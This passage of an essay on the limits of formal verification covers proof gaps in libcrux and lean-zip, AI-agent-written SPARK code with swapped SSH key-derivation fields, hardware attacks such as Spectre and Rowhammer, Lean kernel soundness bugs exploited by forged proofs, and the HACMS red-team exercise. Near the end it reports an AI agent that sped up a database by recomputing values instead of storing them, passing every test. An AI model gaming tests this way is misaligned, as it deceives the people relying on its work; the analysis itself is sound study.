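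The other specification error concerns the number-theoretic transform, which rewrites polynomials so that a computer can multiply them quickly. The result must go through the inverse transform before it can be added to ordinary polynomials. The specification of encryption left out the inverse in one of two places, so it added numbers in different representations.

In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification wrong. Symbolic Software argues that even a complete proof would only have shown that the decompression code met the wrong definition, but correct code cannot meet a definition that conflicts with it. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. The errors survived because nobody ran that part of the proof. Cryspen's build files *admitted* the module that would have connected the code to the specification, which means that F\* accepted the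 module's claims without checking them.

Kobeissi's third example is a false lemma. A routine in ML-KEM unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, but according to the lemma each one fits into a single bit. F\* would have rejected the lemma if it had checked it, but Cryspen's build files accepted slow proofs without checking them unless somebody changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that changed it. The project's status page listed the file as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", F\*'s term for a superficial check.

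The remaining error is in the definition of a multiplication instruction on Intel processors, on which the proofs of the fast ML-DSA code rely. The definition multiplied x by x instead of x by y. F\* could not detect the error because the developers had hidden the definition from its solver and had used unproved axioms about multiplication instead. The axioms describe the instruction correctly, so they contradict the definition. For x = 3 and y = 2, the definition gives 9, while an axiom that treats multiplication by a power of two as a shift gives 6.

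Anything can be proved from a contradiction, but the existing proofs could not have used this one because, by Symbolic Software's own account, the solver had no access to the definition. Symbolic Software's conclusion that F\* would accept incorrect code therefore goes too far for those proofs. The danger was that a later proof might reveal the definition and then succeed whatever the code did.

None of the four errors made a program compute a wrong result, so they do not refute the claim that proved code does not fail. This is partly because three of the four were in places where nobody had checked the proof, though users who relied on the status page would have thought someone had.

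### The developers' reply

Bhargavan (2026) answered Kobeissi's first findings on 12 February 2026, before Kobeissi had published any of these four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, he acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, including the SHA-3 substitute, which he wrote himself. He maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited people to look for some. He also noted that libcrux was a young library in pre-release and that Cryspen documented which modules it had proved.

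His better evidence comes from nine years of use of HACL\*, the older library. HACL\* has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified F\*, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different platforms. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. More commonly, users reported bugs in the unverified C, which is only 1.3% of the code. As with seL4, the people who count the bugs also wrote the code, but Firefox and Linux have used HACL\*, so many outsiders have had reason to test it.

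Symbolic Software replied by citing the two specification errors and the false lemma, and complained that Bhargavan had addressed only two of the six bugs known by then. Bhargavan's reply did not mention hpke-rs, whose repeating nonces were among the most serious bugs. Symbolic Software also accused Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and then adopting them under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's side is less well documented, though its security notice of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues.

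Bhargavan's account conflicts with the build files on one substantive point. He wrote that Cryspen accepts a change to the code only after all of the code has been reverified. If Symbolic Software is right that the automated builds never switched on the slow proofs, this was not true of the module with the false lemma. A prover can't catch a false lemma that it is never run on, and running it on everything would have taken only computing time. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library but judged that the two companies handled them differently. He pointed in particular to documentation, clear statements of what the proofs cover, and automatic proof runs.

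### When the model differs from the program

Cryspen's proofs also depend on hax, which translates Rust into F\* in 35 steps, none of which anybody has proved correct. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports five small cryptographic programs that Kobeissi wrote to exploit differences between the Rust program and its translation. Three passed F\*'s full check. These programs show what the tools would accept, but he did not find them in Cryspen's library, libcrux.

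One program prepares a secret key for Ed25519. It should clear the highest bit of the key, but sets it instead. The next line tells F\* to *assume* that the bit is clear. This doesn't affect the running program, but in F\* it contradicts the previous line, so every later statement about the function is provable. Signatures made with the key still pass ordinary tests. A programmer who made this mistake might plausibly assume it away under pressure to complete the proof.

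hax translates Rust's plus sign into an addition that stops the program if the result is too large. Rust test builds do the same, but in release builds the number normally wraps around. This difference doesn't matter if the proof shows that no overflow can occur, unless unverified code calls the function with numbers excluded by the proof's assumptions. The released program then continues with a wrong result that cannot occur in the model.

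Kobeissi's example with ChaCha20, a standard cipher, is less convincing. ChaCha20 rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, and hax's library doesn't specify for F\* what rotation does. Symbolic Software writes that a weak version with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also verify. That holds if the specification requires only that the program doesn't crash. If the specification also defined the cipher with the right rotation amounts, F\* would have to prove that rotating by 15 gives the same result as rotating by 16. It couldn't prove that without any information about rotation, so it would reject the code.

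### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026 a programmer looked for bugs in lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!*, describes the experiment. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that for any data shorter than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

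The programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to an AI agent with a fuzzer and several tools for detecting memory errors. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found two bugs, and no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The true sum is then 2^64 + 23, which wraps to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and uses the operating system to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. This is the wrapping addition from the first section, here in the runtime of a program that had been proved correct.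 The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved no theorems. This code also used the size stated in the file without checking it. If the stated size was several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file.

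The blog's author considers the absence of memory errors in the proved code the more remarkable result, and compares it with CompCert, whose bugs were also in its unverified front end. But the theorem that people are most likely to quote explains little of this absence, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor has produced, whereas an attacker can send the decompressor any bytes, including malformed input. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, though lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format.

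### Two swapped fields in SSH

*The Prover Is the Judge* gives an example of a proof that left out the property that mattered. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI agents write a collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. The tool GNATprove works out what has to be true for the code to be correct and passes these proof obligations to automatic solvers. The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 obligations, all of them proved.

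Part of it implements SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. After the handshake, each side derives several keys by hashing a shared secret K, a value H that summarises the handshake, a letter X that indicates the key's purpose, and a session identifier. The standard prescribes the order K, H, X, identifier, but the agent used K, X, H, identifier. Every obligation was proved, and the handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, appeared to succeed because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. OpenSSH and the agent's program then could not read each other's first encrypted packet.

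The mistake probably did not make the keys easier to guess, since the hash still included the same inputs. But two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without trouble, so only a test against somebody else's software could reveal it. No proof failed, because the 1,190 obligations for the SSH code covered only run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. Philipp's agents proved full functional correctness for just a few components, among them the hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange function. A further 5,039 obligations belong to a human-written data structure. The total of 49,280 is therefore a poor measure of how much is known about the collection.

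A similar error occurred in FrodoKEM. The agent's code always packed two message bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. Again all the obligations were proved, and the code gave the right results on the official test values for the smallest set. The test values for the larger sets exposed the error.

The method is still attractive because it takes little time and money. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compared six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer had needed for similar work. The ratio is about 40 to 1, or 20 to 1 counting time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions. He calls this single comparison illustrative only, and it concerns a proof that the program doesn't crash, not that it computes the right thing.

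### Should the proof reach further?

In none of these cases did a running program violate a correct theorem that a prover had actually checked. Advocates of end-to-end proof can fairly conclude that the proofs were too short, and for most of the failures one can say what a longer proof would have needed:

| Failure | Where the mistake was | What would have excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert's wrong translations | Unproved front end | A proof of the front end |
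| Verdi's lost data | Unproved shim | A proof of the shim, with a model of how opening a file can fail |
| KRACK | Property missing from the theorem | A requirement to install each key only once |
| Repeating nonces in hpke-rs | Unproved code | A proof that the counter never wraps |
| ML-KEM specification errors | Specification that nobody had checked against the code | Running the proof |
| Wrong multiplication in libcrux | Definition hidden behind axioms | Proving the axioms from the definition |
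| Buffer overflow in Lean | Trusted runtime | A proof of the runtime's C++ code |
| Swapped fields in SSH | Property missing from the theorem | A formal version of the SSH standard |

Most of the fixes are ordinary engineering. CompCert's developers later extended their proof to more of the front end, and the counter in hpke-rs needed a one-line fix that a prover could easily check. More proof would have prevented these mistakes, so they don't support an argument against proof in general.

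KRACK is the best support for the opposite conclusion, that every proof stops somewhere an attacker can go. The attack came twelve years after the Stanford proof. The missing requirement fits in one sentence, but people first had to realise that installing a key was a step that could go wrong. Somebody wrote each entry in the table's last column after learning how the system had failed. A designer who wants to rule out such failures in advance has no list of missing properties to work through, and a prover cannot supply one.

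These two conclusions apply to different gaps. People can see an unproved component in the build files, estimate the work needed to prove it, and test it heavily in the meantime. Fonseca's team could aim tests at the shim because they knew exactly where the proofs stopped. Attackers can find such places just as easily, for example by reading seL4's published assumptions. But neither the code nor the proof shows that a property is missing. A longer proof helps only if its stated goal happens to be one that the flawed behaviour would violate, such as the secrecy of the traffic instead of the secrecy of the key.

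The record is also evidence against using proof alone. Comparing two machines exposed the faulty SHA-3 substitute, and connecting to OpenSSH exposed the swapped fields. These tests take little effort, and they work because they use something that the proof's author did not write. A proof compares a program with a specification from the same project, and often the same person or AI agent wrote both and may have misread the standard both times. Philipp suggests that standards bodies should publish formal specifications alongside the prose, so that projects don't each have to write their own. That would probably have caught the SSH error, but not KRACK, because the faulty instruction was in the standard.

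## Hardware, proof checkers and the question whether any proof is complete

A longer proof could have covered most of the software in which those failures occurred. It is harder to prove anything about the machine that runs the software. A theorem about a program describes a model of the processor and its memory, so an attack can succeed where the real hardware differs from the model, even if every theorem is true.

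### A check that the processor runs ahead of

Suppose the processor reaches the repaired length check from the first section, which has been proved correct, before the value of *size* has arrived from memory. Waiting could take hundreds of cycles, so the processor predicts the outcome of the check from past outcomes and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path, leaving the program's registers and memory as if the discarded instructions had never run. But the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, still holds whatever those instructions fetched.

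Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits these traces. An attacker sends many valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then sends an invalid one. Before the check rejects that request, the processor briefly works with a byte from beyond the block. If the code that follows uses the byte to choose which memory location to read next, the location that ends up in the cache depends on the byte's value. An attacker who shares the machine can time memory accesses to find that location and infer the byte.

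Murray and van Oorschot discuss a two-line C program that reads an array element only if the index is in range. One could model the cache formally and prove that the program affects only the parts of the cache that can hold the program's variables. Before 2018 most engineers would have applied this theorem to real chips without hesitation, and they would have been wrong on many modern chips. A better model would include speculative execution, but some other exotic feature might need adding next year.

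Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the kernel, which the processor is supposed to prevent. Affected processors, most of them Intel's, blocked the read only after passing the value to later instructions, which could leave a trace of it in the cache. The attack worked even if the kernel had no bugs. Operating system developers responded by keeping most kernel memory out of each program's address space, and Intel changed its later designs. Spectre is harder to eliminate because guessing which instructions come next is one of the main reasons modern processors are fast.

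Neither attack breaks seL4's theorems about functional correctness or integrity, since the attacker reads data without altering anything, though he may read a password and then use it. The attacks do not contradict the confidentiality theorem either, because it covers what the kernel stores and excludes timing channels. This exclusion was public, but anyone who took "confidentiality" to mean that secrets stay secret would have been badly misled.

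### Memory that changes without a write

Rowhammer is a more serious problem for a kernel proof. Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge, which the machine refreshes many times a second. The cells lie in rows so close together that repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from its neighbours and flip some of their bits before the next refresh. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program needs access only to its own memory to cause these flips.

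A single flipped bit can let a program overwrite the kernel's data. Suppose the tables the processor uses to translate addresses place one page of a program's memory in physical frame 1000. If the bit worth 16 changes from 0 to 1, the entry points to frame 1016. If that frame holds the kernel's data, the program can overwrite it with ordinary instructions, which the processor will allow because the table permits them. Researchers at Google used flips in these tables to take control of a Linux machine in 2015. Manufacturers later added defences to memory chips, but in 2020 another group still produced flips in 13 of 42 newer modules.

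A formal model usually treats memory as a function m from addresses to bytes. Writing to address a produces a new function m′ such that

m′(b) = m(b) for every address b other than a.

seL4's proofs assume that memory changes only through the steps they model, which is sometimes false on a chip vulnerable to Rowhammer. The integrity theorem applies to a state s whose authority stays within the policy, auth(s) ⊆ P, and limits what each step can change. A bit flip outside the model can leave the machine in a state whose authority exceeds P, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantees of functional correctness and confidentiality fail too.

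Murray and van Oorschot point out that the attack makes the proof irrelevant to that machine but does not refute it, because no observation can refute a valid deduction. They describe the assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it as *implicit*. Hardly anyone would have thought to list it before 2014, since it was part of how people represented memory.

Other mismatches are harmless, but establishing that can take a lot of reading. Narges Khakpour and colleagues proved that programs on a 32-bit Arm processor are isolated from one another. Arm's manual leaves some instruction results "UNKNOWN", so they may vary from chip to chip and from moment to moment, but the formal model gives all of them a single fixed value. One could therefore prove that a certain instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is true in the model but false of real chips. Murray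 and van Oorschot think that the isolation theorems are unaffected, because the manual forbids unknown values from revealing protected data. To reach that judgement they had to examine a model of about 7,000 lines with isolation specifically in mind, and the same model could be useless for proving a different property.

### Time protection

Heiser's group responded to timing attacks with a design called time protection. Operating systems already stop one program from accessing another's memory. In *Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction* (2019), Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Heiser argued that operating systems should also stop one program from affecting how long another takes to run. The researchers built a prototype in seL4 for Arm and x86 processors.

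Programs affect one another's timing through shared hardware such as caches, so the kernel has to divide each shared part or reset it. It can divide a large cache by choosing which memory each domain receives. A one-megabyte cache with 64-byte lines, in which each address can go into any of the 16 lines of one set, has 2^20 / (64 × 16) = 1,024 sets. A 4,096-byte page of memory occupies 64 consecutive sets, so pages fall into 1,024/64 = 16 groups, called colours, and pages of different colours never compete for space. If one domain gets only pages of the first eight colours and another gets the rest, neither can push the other's data out of the cache, but each has only half the cache and half the memory. The domains would still share the kernel's own code, so each gets its own copy of the kernel.

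The small caches next to the processor core and the tables it uses for prediction cannot be divided this way, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches between domains. Clearing takes longer if the old domain has changed a lot of data, so the duration could itself leak information. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

All this depends on the processor letting the kernel clear all the state that can leak information through timing. Ge, Yarom and Heiser found in 2018 that mainstream x86 and Arm processors did not allow this. Nils Wistoff and colleagues reported in 2021 that clearing by software alone was also inadequate on a simple open-source RISC-V processor. Adding a single instruction to the hardware closed all five timing channels they had measured.

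Proving time protection is more feasible than it sounds, because the proof doesn't need to predict how long any instruction takes. It only has to assume that timing depends on a known set of hardware state, all of which the kernel divides or resets. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of this kind for a general model of an operating system. That is still some way from a theorem about seL4's C code, and the project's list of finished proofs doesn't include time protection. Manufacturers also rarely publish enough about their chips for outsiders to confirm the assumption about timing.

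Even a finished proof would cover only part of Spectre. It would guarantee that one domain cannot read the traces another leaves behind, but it would not protect programs in the same domain from each other, such as a browser and a script from a website. Nor would it rule out Meltdown, in which the attacker reads forbidden memory and decodes the traces within his own domain, before the kernel switches to another. Preventing Meltdown requires either a processor without the flaw or an address space with no secrets in it.

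### Proving the processor too

Another approach is to include the processor in the proof. Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues did this in *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). Their system receives network packets and switches a light bulb on or off. They described the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor in the same proof assistant, Rocq, and proved one theorem about the whole system's inputs and outputs.

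The light-bulb system removes a layer of trust that remains in most other projects. When seL4's developers check their compiled kernel, they rely on a formal description of Arm instructions, and an error in it could make the theorem false for the actual chip. In the light-bulb system, the compiler and the processor are both proved correct against the same formal description of RISC-V instructions, so they would still fit together even if that description differed from the official RISC-V manual. The final theorem doesn't mention the description.

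Erbsen and colleagues proved a *description* of a processor correct. They still had to trust the tools that turn such a description into a circuit, the reprogrammable chip they ran it on, their model of the network hardware, and Rocq itself. Their processor is also tiny compared with a phone or server processor, whose design is normally a trade secret.

The approach would not automatically prevent the attacks described above. A processor can be vulnerable to Spectre and still be proved to implement its instruction set perfectly, because instruction sets define what happens to registers and memory but not how long it takes. To exclude Spectre, somebody has to write a stricter contract, perhaps one that limits what discarded instructions may leave in the cache. This is the problem of the missing property again, one layer down. Rowhammer arises lower still, from the physics of the memory cells,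 which a description in ones and zeros leaves out.

### Errors in the proof checker

A program also has to check the proof. In Lean, the kernel does this (it is unrelated to an operating system kernel), and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes it as the smallest and most trusted piece of the system. If the kernel has a soundness bug, a mistake that lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, a forger could "prove" any statement, including one about the security of a program.

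Such bugs were rare before 2026. Then five came to light within about a month:

| Fixed in 2026 | Found by | What it put at risk | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Proofs checked alongside malicious code, which had easier ways to cheat anyway | The recommended procedure was unaffected |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Proofs from untrusted sources, even under the recommended procedure | nanoda lacked the bug but had recently had another; lean4lean shared it |
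| 21 August (comparing terms) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Proofs from untrusted sources | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August (recognising propositions) | The same | Proofs from untrusted sources | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably lacked the bug |
| 21 August (memory management) | The same | Proofs from untrusted sources, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

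The recommended procedure uses a tool, comparator, to confirm that an untrusted file proves the intended theorem. Lean (2026) noted that the first bug opened no new line of attack. The second was much worse. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a missing check in the kernel, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

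Lean fixed the other three in a patch on 21 August 2026, though people sometimes date them to September because Lean's notes of 14 September describe them in detail. The one in memory management was a 32-bit counter that could wrap, like the sum in the length check. It was in the runtime, the same body of C++ code that contained the overflow found through lean-zip. The August patch also stopped Lean from using older versions of an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, since bugs in that library could make Lean's results wrong. Lean's "small trusted kernel" evidently depends on a good deal of other code, including the runtime and this library.

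All three August bugs required deliberately constructed input. A team writing its own proofs in good faith would have been very unlikely to prove something false by accident, so the bugs give little reason to doubt existing results, but they matter to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

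A related error was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that one of Lean's text functions, when compiled, gave an answer that differed from its logical definition on an extreme input. The security company found the error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It could affect only proofs that rely on compiled code for some of the calculation. Lean lists an extra axiom for these proofs, so a reader who checks the list can see that the trusted computing base includes the compiler.

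### How far a second checker helps

The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written independently by different people, such as nanoda, which is implemented in Rust. This works very well against accidental errors. If three checkers each had a one per cent chance of missing a given mistake, and those chances were independent, all three would miss it one time in a million.

A forger deliberately looks for one flaw in each checker and puts everything needed to exploit them into a single file, so an additional checker means finding one more bug rather than dividing the forger's chances by a hundred. Kumar's file contained a false proof that passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, through two unrelated bugs. lean4lean might well have accepted it too, because it contained the same faulty part, carried over from the official kernel. Kumar thought the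 combination was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean's notes of 28 July 2026 therefore tell users who may face malicious proofs to keep both checkers up to date.

Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena, and he has written one, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Its first test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the AI model Claude. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that by that evening nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the whole proof, and lean4lean had accepted each of its 175,187 modules.

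In a joint statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), Lean's users and developers explain that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have a proof "relative to set theory" that they cannot accept anything false. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the claim but left out the words about set theory, which contain the remaining assumption.

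*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why some such assumption always remains. Safe(P) is the statement that, for every number n, program P breaks no rule in its first n steps. If a theory T, such as set theory, proves Safe(P) but the statement is false, then P breaks a rule at some particular step, and T can also prove that by following the calculation that far. T then proves both Safe(P) and its negation. So if T proves Safe(P) and is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction, Safe(P) is true.

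This is reassuring only if we trust that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can, but then we have to trust that theory. Consistency is also the same sort of statement as Safe(P), since it means that for every n, the nth possible proof does not end in a contradiction. In this sense, a safety proof replaces one unproved statement about infinitely many cases with another.

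This is a weak objection to verified software, though. Mathematicians have worked in set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and an attacker who needed one would have to overturn much of mathematics. All five bugs in the table were fixable programming mistakes. The consistency of logic is the safest assumption behind a proof about a kernel, far safer than assumptions about how memory chips behave.

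### The dilemma

The claim that only a complete proof is adequate has a problem on either reading of "complete". If it means that the proof has no gaps, no proof about a physical machine qualifies, because every such proof relies on a model of the hardware. No defence is then adequate, and the claim gives no reason to prefer proof to testing. If a complete proof may rest on assumptions, it shows only that the system is secure *if* the hardware matches the model, the checker works and the stated goals are the right ones. People have to judge those conditions by means other than proof.

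Both halves of this are much older than Spectre. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in further work. Nobody would do that for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long, shallow and dull, so people would have to accept a verifier's result on trust.

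Machine checking has answered a large part of the objection that proofs are too dull for people to check carefully. A computer can check every step however tedious the proof is, and the seL4 proof exposed bugs that people had missed. But people still have to understand what has been proved. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem and what it meant for the system well enough to give two lectures on it.

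The Riemann proof also went through a social process. Experts had vetted the statement of the theorem, dozens of people compiled the code, and others ran checkers they had written independently, but nobody read all 17 million lines overnight. Most verified software gets far less attention, which is how a false lemma could remain in libcrux. De Millo and his co-authors were right that trust in a proof depends on what a community does to check it, though wrong to think that people must read the proof first.

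The philosopher James Fetzer made the argument about hardware in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He wrote that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, whose behaviour is a matter for observation. A completely reliable guarantee of its performance was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". A group of verification researchers protested furiously to the journal, complaining mainly that Fetzer had refuted a view nobody competent held, since they all knew that proofs concern models.

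Fetzer was right on the logic, and Rowhammer clearly illustrates his point. But his critics were right that his argument proves less than it seems to. Civil engineers use calculations about idealised steel to work out whether a bridge will stand, and nobody concludes that they should stop calculating. Murray and van Oorschot draw a different lesson from bridges. They would keep the mathematics but stop calling systems "proved" safe, since no engineer would say that of a bridge. Following De Millo and his co-authors, they add that a proof about software rests on far more assumptions than one in pure mathematics.

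Krentsel and colleagues extend the argument from the machine to the goals. They argue that a proof closes neither the model gap nor the requirement gap, which is the difference between the stated goals and what people want. In one of their cases, an AI agent made a database six times faster and passed every correctness test. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program recomputed each value on request instead of storing it. The requirements didn't include the rule that a database must store what its users give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to include it. More realistic test data would have revealed the problem, but the rule would still have been missing from the requirements.

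They argue that nobody can certify the requirements as complete, because that would mean showing, for every situation that might matter, that the requirements permit exactly what the responsible people would accept. Those people know part of what they want only when they see it violated, and they change their minds as they learn. Listing all the situations would also require a perfect model of the world, and the lack of one is the other gap. The argument is convincing for a web service that changes every week, but less so for a device with one fixed task, such as switching a light bulb, whose requirements may fit on a page. The model gap does not shrink in the same way for such a device, since Rowhammer works on a memory chip in a sealed box.

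The best reply to all these critics is that, although proofs are conditional, software without a proof depends on the same processor and memory, and on its own code as well. Rowhammer threatens both Linux and seL4, but an attacker on Linux can also look for bugs in millions of lines of kernel code. In a passage that Murray and van Oorschot quote, Cormac Herley and van Oorschot say that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. For seL4, those assumptions concern start-up code, device drivers and the choice of chip.

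The reply is sound, but it needs two qualifications. First, a short list of assumptions can still leave a lot to attack. The assumption that the hardware behaves correctly takes up one line, but it covers a processor with billions of transistors that the buyer cannot inspect. Second, the list is limited to what its writers can imagine. In 2009, seL4's developers could assume correct hardware in general terms, but that assumption gave nobody a reason to look for memory bits that flip when a neighbouring row is accessed repeatedly.

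Murray and van Oorschot add that proofs are a brittle kind of assurance, because a system may have to give up features or run only in restricted settings to keep the assumptions true. If an assumption fails anyway, the theorem that depends on it guarantees nothing. When a system has several theorems with different assumptions, some may still apply. For example, seL4's integrity theorem survived Spectre, but Rowhammer invalidated all of its theorems.

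The claim that a finished proof is *enough* holds only in its conditional form, which hardly anyone disputes. The dilemma is a bigger problem for the other claim, that nothing weaker than proof will do. People believe the formal model of an Arm processor because researchers tested it against real chips on a great many inputs. Anyone who relies on a theorem about machine code has therefore already accepted testing as good enough for the hardware underneath. They may have good reasons to treat software differently, such as that attackers can reach it more easily or that it changes more often, but these are reasons about cost and risk, which have to be weighed case by case.

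## Whether less than complete proof can be enough

If people accept testing for the hardware, they may be able to accept less than complete proof for some of the software too. Engineers have tried three alternatives to complete proof: proving a small part of a system and isolating the rest, guaranteeing a weaker property for all the code, and making attacks cost more than they bring in.

### A helicopter with a proved kernel

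DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried the first approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which aimed to produce vehicle software that is functionally correct and has suitable safety and security properties. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the program, describe it in *The HACMS program*. HACMS used two aircraft, a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry pilots but flies autonomously.

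The program began with a Red Team of professional penetration testers, who had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight by instructing it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the Red Team could also have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

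The helicopter has one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground and running the camera. The mission software was originally a single application on Linux. In Klein and colleagues' simplified account, Boeing's engineers first moved it unchanged into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself did not improve security. They then split it into several isolated parts with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the code for communications, cryptography and mission management in Ivory, to run directly on seL4. Ivory is a language that rules out memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program behaves correctly. They left the camera and Wi-Fi software in a Linux virtual machine, and the network code in ordinary C.

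The design can tolerate flaws in the network code and the camera software. An attacker who controls the network code can alter or inject packets, but he can't forge a command that the cryptography component will accept, because the ground station encrypts its traffic. If he controls the camera's virtual machine, he can send false data to the mission manager, which therefore has to check what it receives.

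For the next test of the rebuilt aircraft, the Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, and this time also administrator access to the Linux partition. They could not break in remotely, escape from the partition or disrupt the flight. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying, they destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer while it flew a mission, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

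Six weeks without a break-in is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the formula used for Paddy and Brian, a team that needs two weeks on average to break in has a 5% chance of finding nothing in six weeks, and a team that needs ten weeks has a 55% chance. A hostile government could search for years. The comparison with the first test is more informative, because six weeks was enough to break into every vehicle in that test. But the original quadcopter had no security at all, so some of the improvement must have come from adding authentication, which would have helped even without a proof.

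Klein and colleagues claim that the system is highly robust "even without formal proof of its overall security". If they are right, the system is a counterexample to the strict claim that only a proof from the security goal to the running code is adequate. An advocate of end-to-end proof can answer that the design depends on seL4, the part with the proof, to confine the rest of the system. HACMS is consistent with the narrower claim that the confining kernel must be proved, but did not test it. A test would have required the same Red Team to try to break out of the same design on an unproved kernel.

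The isolation was also less fully proved than the advocate's answer suggests. Virtual machines use Arm's hypervisor extensions, and the version of seL4 that supported them had only a proof of functional correctness, so the integrity theorem apparently did not cover the kernel that confined the Red Team. The proof about the program that sets up the initial permissions covered a model of it, not its code, and the argument from the components to the safety of the flight was informal. HACMS also assumed the hardware was correct, although an attacker who can run any code in one partition is well placed to try Rowhammer.

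### A weaker guarantee for all the code

The first rebuilt quadcopter did not use seL4. Its developers proved that its software is memory-safe, drops every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. This was far less than proving functional correctness for its roughly 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, but the Red Team failed to break into this version too.

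Memory safety is the weak property that developers most often try to guarantee everywhere. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the length check could still wrap and accept a bad request, but the program would stop before copying anything past the end of the block. The same protection would catch the caller's mistake, but it would not stop a request for another user's password stored inside the block.

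Google's figures for Android suggest that this protection works very well against the flaws it targets. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports about 5 million lines of Rust in the platform and one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. Because the Rust rate is based on a single case, the true rate could plausibly be almost five times higher, but it would still be about a thousand times lower than the rate for the older code. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, since people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

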